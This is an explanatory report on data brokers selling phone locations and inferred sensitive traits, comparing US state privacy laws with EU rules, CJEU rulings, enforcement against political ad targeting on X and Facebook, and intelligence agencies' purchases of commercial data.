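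On 19 August 2026, the immigrant rights group We Are CASA and 11 other organisations asked Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, to investigate several companies. They allege that Penlink is selling Marylanders' phone locations to law enforcement through Webloc. They also accuse companies including Motorola, Thomson Reuters and Flock Safety of selling car locations from licence plate cameras. Some of the companies have contracts with ICE.

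Penlink called the allegations false and said that it does not process or sell Marylanders' precise locations. Thomson Reuters also denied breaking the law. Penlink did not answer questions about Citizen Lab's finding that the Baltimore County police had a contract for Webloc. Penlink's denial could be true if it filters out Marylanders' phones, but then the county's police would be paying for a tool that leaves out most of the phones around them. Brown's office declined to comment on the complaint.

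The complaint will not settle whether Maryland's ban covers inferences, because location is sensitive under the law whatever anyone infers from it. Location bans are therefore useful against the mosque and rally searches described earlier, since they remove the data those searches start from. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), Virginia banned the sale of precise locations in July and Connecticut's ban was due to start in October. New Jersey banned the sale of all sensitive data on 30 June, even by people or companies that hold data on very few consumers.

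### The gap between "revealing" and inferring

Many state laws define sensitive data as data "revealing" a listed trait, such as religion. An invented case shows how a buyer can get round this wording:

1. A state bans the sale of data revealing religious beliefs.
2. A broker sells a file of card purchases, with the name, address and time for each one. Nothing in it mentions religion.
3. The buyer's model finds households that never shop on Sunday mornings and have other habits in common with known churchgoers. It labels them "likely churchgoer".
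4. The label did not exist when the broker sold the file, so the broker can say that it sold no sensitive data.

The buyer may have broken the law instead, since many states require consent to process sensitive data, and making the label is arguably processing. But an outsider would find it hard to prove that the buyer made the label, and state privacy laws generally do not apply if the buyer is a government agency.

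In StateScoop's *AI-driven data inferencing is outpacing state privacy protections, watchdogs warn*, Eric Null, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that data reveals a trait if someone can infer the trait from it, so the data deserves the same protection. The wording allows this reading, which would require no new law and would make the sale in step 2 illegal.

Taken literally, though, it covers almost everything. Even a Like for Britney Spears was evidence of sexuality in the Facebook study, and no legislature meant to treat pop music as sensitive data. Sara Geoghegan of EPIC gave the example of a dialysis centre, where one location point could mean that a car broke down there, but three visits a week of three hours each suggest kidney disease. A judge following Null would have to decide how strong the evidence must be before data "reveals" something.

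It is less clear whether laws covering data that reveals a person's religion apply to wrong inferences. If a broker labels an atheist "likely churchgoer", the label reveals nothing true about that person's religion. Vendors often got religion wrong in Pew's audit, so a seller could argue that its labels are too unreliable to reveal anything. That argument would be awkward for a company that charges for the labels, but a court might have to consider it.

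Some states avoid these problems by asking what someone uses the data for. Colorado's 2023 rules treat an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to indicate a listed trait, whether or not it is right. Washington's health privacy law covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. The differences matter a great deal to a person who wants to challenge a guess:

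| Law | Treatment of an inference | Political opinion listed as sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Personal information that people can see and make brokers delete | No |
| Colorado | Sensitive if used to indicate a listed trait | No |
| Connecticut | People can ask to see it | No |
| Maryland | Sensitive if it counts as "revealing" a listed trait | No |
| Washington (health data only) | Covered if it concerns health | No |

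Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave Connecticut consumers the right to see inferences, according to Miller Nash's *The State of State Privacy Laws* (2025). Quinlan mentions restrictions on sensitive inferences among the recent amendments in five states, including Delaware and New Hampshire, so more states may move towards Colorado's approach.

The last column matters most for politics. None of these five laws treats a label such as "Likely Republican Voter" as sensitive, so a broker can sell it without relying on the gap described above. California lists "philosophical beliefs" and union membership, and a lawyer could argue that the first covers some political views, but party preference fits it poorly. Legislators may have left out political opinion because they are also candidates, and candidates and parties depend on commercial voter files. Closing the inference gap would protect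 religion and sexuality far better than politics unless legislators also added political opinion to the lists.

Nicholas Stewart, who runs the criminal justice group Justice Education Project, told a panel covered by StateScoop that privacy law "does not govern what they infer". That is an overstatement for California and Colorado, but it is close to true for inferred party labels in much of the country.

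### Naming the buyers

If a buyer infers a sensitive trait from personal data, people need to know who the buyers are. Minnesota and Oregon require companies to name them, as Acxiom's files did, while California requires companies to disclose only the categories of buyers.

Laws that require companies to name the buyers of personal data have gaps. Oregon lets a company list everyone to whom it has disclosed any personal data, even if some of them never received the data of the person asking. Minnesota allows this only when the company does not keep separate records for each person. Neither list shows what a buyer did with the data, so someone who wanted to trace an inference would have to send a new request to every company on the list, and then to each of those companies' customers.

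Minnesota also lets people question profiling that contributes to an important decision, such as one about housing. They can ask for an explanation and a fresh evaluation, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States*. This could help someone whose insurer used a wrong inference, but not someone whom a campaign or private investigator had sorted by party, since neither would be making that kind of decision.

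### The case against stricter rules

Stanford HAI lists public health research, fraud detection and identity checks as good uses of brokers' data. A bank may need an independent record of names and addresses to check that an applicant is real, but it doesn't need a guess about the applicant's religion. A legislature could ban the sale of labels describing people's beliefs without affecting fraud checks. Existing state laws already exempt many credit and banking records.

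The objection about research is stronger. Pew could test the accuracy of party and religion labels only because vendors were willing to sell them. A total ban would have made that audit, some of the best evidence against the labels, much harder. An exemption for research would help if it did not let companies pass off marketing as research.

Businesses complain mostly about cost. At a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, the Republican chair, Gus Bilirakis, called the mix of state laws "confusing" for companies and noted that some states offer no protection. Connecticut will also charge brokers $2,500 a year to register, and New Jersey's fees can reach $1.5 million, which could drive out small brokers and leave the market to the largest.

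The SECURE Data Act would replace the state laws with one national standard. It would require consent for processing sensitive data and let people delete their data and opt out of its sale. Frank Pallone, the committee's leading Democrat, said it would end Maryland's sale ban and California's single deletion request, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC objected that companies could keep using data however they liked as long as they disclosed it in a privacy policy, which few people read. Companies would spend less complying with one national law, but that would be true of a strong law as well as a weak one, so lower costs alone don't justify this bill.

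The First Amendment objection to regulating inferences is harder to answer. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent. The Court ruled that the law restricted speech because it singled out marketing and drug companies while letting others use the same records. A broker could argue that "this person probably votes Republican" is an opinion, and that the First Amendment protects selling it.

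The majority also suggested that a broader privacy law, allowing sales only in a few justified cases, would be easier to defend. By that reasoning, Maryland's general ban on selling sensitive data should be easier to defend than its restriction on sales to immigration agencies, which targets particular buyers. A ban on selling political labels would be harder still to defend if it covered campaigns, because courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. Legislators could reduce that risk by regulating brokers and leaving campaigns free to make their own inferences from what voters tell them.

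## European rules on inferred beliefs and their enforcement

American courts have not decided whether state laws on data "revealing" a sensitive trait also cover data that someone could use to infer it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also uses "revealing", and the EU's highest court has ruled on what the word means.

### A partner's name on a Lithuanian website

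Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing" a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Processing includes collecting, analysing and selling. The ten exceptions include explicit consent, information that people have clearly made public themselves, and records that a party, church or union keeps about its own members.

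Lithuania required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and published the declarations online. The director of an environmental organisation did not file one, and the state's ethics commission ruled that this broke the law. The director challenged the ruling in court, arguing that publication would violate the privacy of everyone named. The Lithuanian court referred the case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as Case C-184/20.

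The form did not ask about sexuality, but a man who names a male partner has in effect disclosed his own. The judges had to decide whether the partner's name was sensitive data. One argument against this was that "concerning" implies a more direct link to the trait than "revealing" does. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court replied that this reading would protect some sensitive traits less than others. On 1 August 2022 it held that Article 9 covers data that discloses sexual orientation indirectly, through comparison or deduction. *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, applies the ruling to every trait listed in Article 9, including political views.

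The ruling largely closes the loophole the hypothetical broker used in the churchgoer example. A European buyer who labels a household "likely churchgoer" is processing data about religion, whatever records the label came from. The broker that sold the card purchases may also have broken the law, if someone could deduce religion from those purchases.

### How weak the evidence can be

A partner's name is very strong evidence of sexuality, but most inferences in this market rest on much weaker clues. Two later CJEU rulings dealt with some of these. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023) concerned Facebook's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, such as gay dating sites and political party sites. The court held that Article 9 can apply whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. If a company collects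 sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

In *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024), the court held that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data even though the customer may be buying it for someone else, because a probable link to the customer's health is enough.

These rulings treat even a wrong label as sensitive data, a question that remains open in American states that protect "revealing" data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, had already taken the same view in its guidelines on social media. It considers placing users in a religious or political category to be sensitive processing "regardless of whether the categorization is correct/true or not". A broker could not defend itself in Europe by showing that its religion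 labels are often wrong.

No ruling has set a minimum strength for the evidence. Taken literally, the court's reasoning would cover even weak evidence, such as a Like for Britney Spears. The EDPB's guidelines avoid that result for platforms. Under them, a platform does not fall under Article 9 merely because it holds data that could support such inferences, provided that it draws none and takes steps to prevent them. This rule is workable for a platform but harder to apply to a broker, which does not control what its buyers infer from the data.

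A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, leaked in November 2025. It would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly" reveals a trait, which would have undone most of the 2022 ruling. The Commission dropped this change from the version it published on 19 November and instead proposed new exceptions, including one for sensitive data that remains in AI training material despite efforts to remove it. The package needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

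### Rules for advertisements and faces

Three newer laws add narrower bans:

| Law | What it bans | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 26(3), for all platforms since February 2024 | Online platforms showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data | Small platforms, ordinary websites, and advertisements matched to a page's content |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(g), since February 2025 | Systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexuality | Guesses from text, purchases or locations; labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets; police sorting of biometric data; military and national security systems |
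| Political advertising regulation, since October 2025 | Online political advertisements aimed by profiling with sensitive data, or with any personal data that the person did not supply and separately agree to this use of | Newsletters to a party's own members and subscribers |

The DSA ban is stricter than Article 9 of the GDPR because it applies even when users consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirm that the ban still applies where a platform could lawfully process the data under the GDPR.

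The AI Act would stop a company from selling a model like those in the face studies to sort strangers by politics or sexuality. The ban does not cover a language model that infers the same traits from someone's Reddit comments, because comments are not biometric data. Article 9 of the GDPR still applies to the inference, but so do its exceptions, and whoever uses the model could argue that the commenter had made the opinion public. That argument is good if the person wrote about voting, but poor if the model inferred their politics from a comment about cars.

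The political advertising rule would have stopped a European group from using bought location data to choose who saw its online advertisements, as CatholicVote did. The regulation's largest effect has been on Meta and Google, which responded by refusing all political advertisements in the EU. Its disclosure rules have worked less well. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, analysed 65 campaigns on the Dutch industry's central transparency website and found that only 43 named the media channels they had used. The party D66, the election's biggest spender, did not name them for its €2.4 million campaign. The published data also lacked details of how campaigns had chosen their audiences, so outsiders could not check whether they had used sensitive data.

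### The labels advertisers used on X

The DSA also requires large platforms to publish the advertisements they show in the EU. *When Personal Becomes Profitable*, by Bouchaud (2025) of the research group AI Forensics, examines advertisements in X's archive from September 2023 to May 2025. The archive lists some of the keywords each advertiser chose to target or exclude. X applies a keyword to anyone who has posted it or interacted with a post containing it.

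| Advertiser | Use of keywords | Examples | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, home affairs department | Exclude | Marine Le Pen, Viktor Orban, Christian, brexit | 2.2 million |
| TotalEnergies, in France | Exclude | Green politicians, Greta Thunberg, Kosher | 86.3 million |
| McDonald's France | Exclude | A trade union branch at McDonald's, communism, suicide | 59.3 million |
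| Dell, in Germany | Exclude | The far-right party AfD, lesbian | 98.3 million |
| Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, in France | Exclude | Jews, gay, an antidepressant | 62.7 million |
| Shein, in France | Target | Macron, Mélenchon, Allah | 40.4 million |
| AperMode, a "patriotic" French clothing brand | Target | Le Pen, Zemmour, Trump | 3.7 million |

X's policy forbids targeting by political affiliation, but the company offered advertisers more than 10,000 ready-made conversation topics, including "Political affiliation - Rassemblement National", Le Pen's party. This is stronger evidence against X than the keywords, because X wrote the label itself.

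Many of the exclusions seem intended to protect a brand's reputation, for example by keeping its advertisements away from news of a massacre, rather than to sort people by belief. Nintendo, the whisky brand Ballantine's and several other companies used very similar lists of words about the war in Gaza, probably because they shared an advertising agency. But X's exclusions apply to people as well as search results, so a list meant to avoid a topic also hides the advertisement from people who have discussed it.

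The keywords are also poor evidence of belief. If 60 of every 100 people who mention Le Pen oppose her, an advertiser who excludes her name loses more opponents than supporters. Shein's lists do not seem aimed at people on one side of politics. In Spain, its 205 targeted terms included the names of leaders and parties from the left, the right and the Catalan independence movement. EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025) says that Shein targeted users interested in the French far left, but does not mention that President Macron's name was on the same list. AperMode's choices are much easier to interpret because nearly all its political keywords came from the right.

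Bouchaud chose the advertisers arbitrarily because X did not grant the access needed for a complete search, so the results do not show how common the practice is. X also looks worse than its competitors in these results partly because it discloses more about targeting, while Facebook and Instagram publish only the age, sex and location that an advertiser chose. Even X's archive omits some targeting methods. Volunteers who downloaded their own X data found that the French electricity company EDF had targeted people similar to the followers of Greta Thunberg and the French Green party.

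### Reprimands, and a fine for something else

The Commission's advertisements ran in September 2023 in France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Slovenia. They promoted its proposal to detect child abuse material in private messages, which critics say would undermine encryption. The Austrian privacy group noyb argued that the excluded keywords were meant to limit the audience to liberal and left-wing users. The keywords also included communism and the Irish left-wing party Sinn Féin, so the list is more consistent with excluding Eurosceptics, but opposition to the EU is also a political opinion. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the targeting was illegal and that the Commission was fully responsible for it. It reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it, because the Commission had stopped the practice.

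On 24 September 2026 Berlin's data protection authority closed four cases about Facebook advertisements from the 2021 German federal election, finding that the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Left had unlawfully targeted people by their political interests. Rochel (2026) reports in *Politisches Microtargeting von vier Parteien war rechtswidrig* that the parties received reprimands. Germany had already held another federal election before the cases closed. Rijo (2026) notes in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* that noyb published only the first page of each decision, so outsiders cannot read the authority's reasoning. A case against the AfD is still open.

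Nine organisations used Bouchaud's findings in a complaint against X, which they filed on 14 July 2025 with the Commission and with regulators in France, Germany and the Netherlands. They explain the complaint in CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025). GFF, one of the nine, says in *Online platforms* that the German regulator has to pass the complaint to Ireland, where X has its European base. A similar complaint in 2024 led LinkedIn to withdraw an advertising option that used sensitive data.

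Regulators have since acted against X, but over other issues. In November 2025 Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), opened an investigation into how X handles users' appeals. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December, partly because its advertising archive was unreliable and not transparent enough. X is challenging the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join its case.

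The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X would improve the archive and give researchers better access. A board of national regulators had judged X's plan insufficient. The changes should make sensitive targeting easier to find, but the plan does not address the targeting itself. The Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), published in October, concludes that the DSA has not yet made clear how well large platforms' measures against advertising harms work.

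Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Microsoft-Tochter muss Rekordstrafe zahlen* that Microsoft's advertising subsidiary Xandr faces the largest data protection fine in Norwegian history for passing Grindr users' data to many other firms. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.

### Phone locations for sale in Germany

In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion phone location points from a broker. The data covered millions of people, including soldiers, intelligence staff and senior officials. A US Justice Department memorandum later noted that the journalists could reconstruct the movements of tens of thousands of security and military personnel and learn some of their names, family circumstances and hobbies.

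Article 9 does not list location data as sensitive, although Maryland's law does. But a file that size will contain records of repeated visits to mosques, party offices and clinics, and under the Meta ruling a few such records could make the whole file sensitive. The broker would then need explicit consent from the people in it, or another exception. Accepting a weather app's terms is unlikely to count as explicit consent. Selling such files is therefore probably illegal, but to enforce the law a regulator must first find the seller, which may have no office in Europe.

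### Intelligence services as buyers

The GDPR does not restrict what an intelligence service does with such a file, because the regulation excludes activities outside EU law and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Intelligence services still have to respect their own national laws and the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The GDPR does not apply to police investigations either, but a separate directive lets police process sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" and with safeguards.

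The national security exemption covers the agency but not the seller. In 2020 the CJEU held that EU law applies when a state orders phone companies to hand over data for national security, because the companies process the data themselves. By the same reasoning, a broker that sells to a spy agency remains bound by the GDPR. The argument that agencies may buy whatever anyone else may buy is therefore weaker in Europe than in the United States, where such sales are often legal.

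Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a report by a Berlin think tank published on 16 June, collects the evidence of what European agencies buy:

- **Hungary:** At least three intelligence services have used Webloc, the phone-tracking tool that ICE bought, since 2022. Journalists at VSquare and researchers at Citizen Lab published this in April 2026, as the first proof of such systematic use by security agencies in an EU country.
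- **Austria:** The interior ministry bought Tangles, but the government will not say whether it also uses Webloc.
- **France:** The foreign intelligence service asked in 2021 for a law allowing it to buy browsing data. Parliament has not passed one, and it is not known whether the service buys such data anyway.
- **Netherlands:** The intelligence services acquired several bulk datasets, mostly from the internal systems of companies and institutions. The oversight body found faults in how they applied the law, and the government announced improvements in March 2025.

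The Hungarian case is well documented, while the Austrian and French cases show interest in the data rather than its use. None of the four cases shows an agency sorting people by belief. Hungary's services could have used Webloc to list the phones at an opposition rally, but the report does not say they did.

Interface also questioned people who oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies, including the United States and Canada. Ten delegations replied in writing, and six of them said their law placed no explicit limits on the types of commercial data or suppliers an agency could use. All but one said nobody had to inform them of a new contract, and none had binding power to block one. Half said at least some purchases needed prior authorisation. Because a minister's signature could count as authorisation, the researchers later asked at a workshop which countries required approval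 from outside the executive. Delegations from only two countries raised their hands. The answers are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which countries have the better rules.

In Germany, where the journalists obtained their file, the parliament's research service found no clear legal basis for agencies to use advertising data, according to About:intel's *Wanted* (2026). The service also distinguished commercial data from public data, since much of what brokers hold was never public.

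### Europe and the United States compared

The law protects Europeans much more strongly than Americans against inferred party labels, because Article 9 lists political opinion and none of the five state laws compared earlier does. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Berlin cases took three and a half years to produce reprimands and brokers still offer European location data.

The United States is in one respect more open about state purchases, because outsiders can learn about them from contract records, freedom-of-information lawsuits and ODNI's public report. Most of the overseers Interface questioned said they could not report publicly on how much commercial data their agencies access. Fewer cases are known in Europe, but that may be due to secrecy as much as restraint.

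A finding of illegality may change little. In Norway, for example, the oversight body repeatedly reported that the intelligence service was buying metadata from companies, and concluded that this was unlawful under current rules. The defence ministry replied that it now applies the procedures for openly available information to these purchases.
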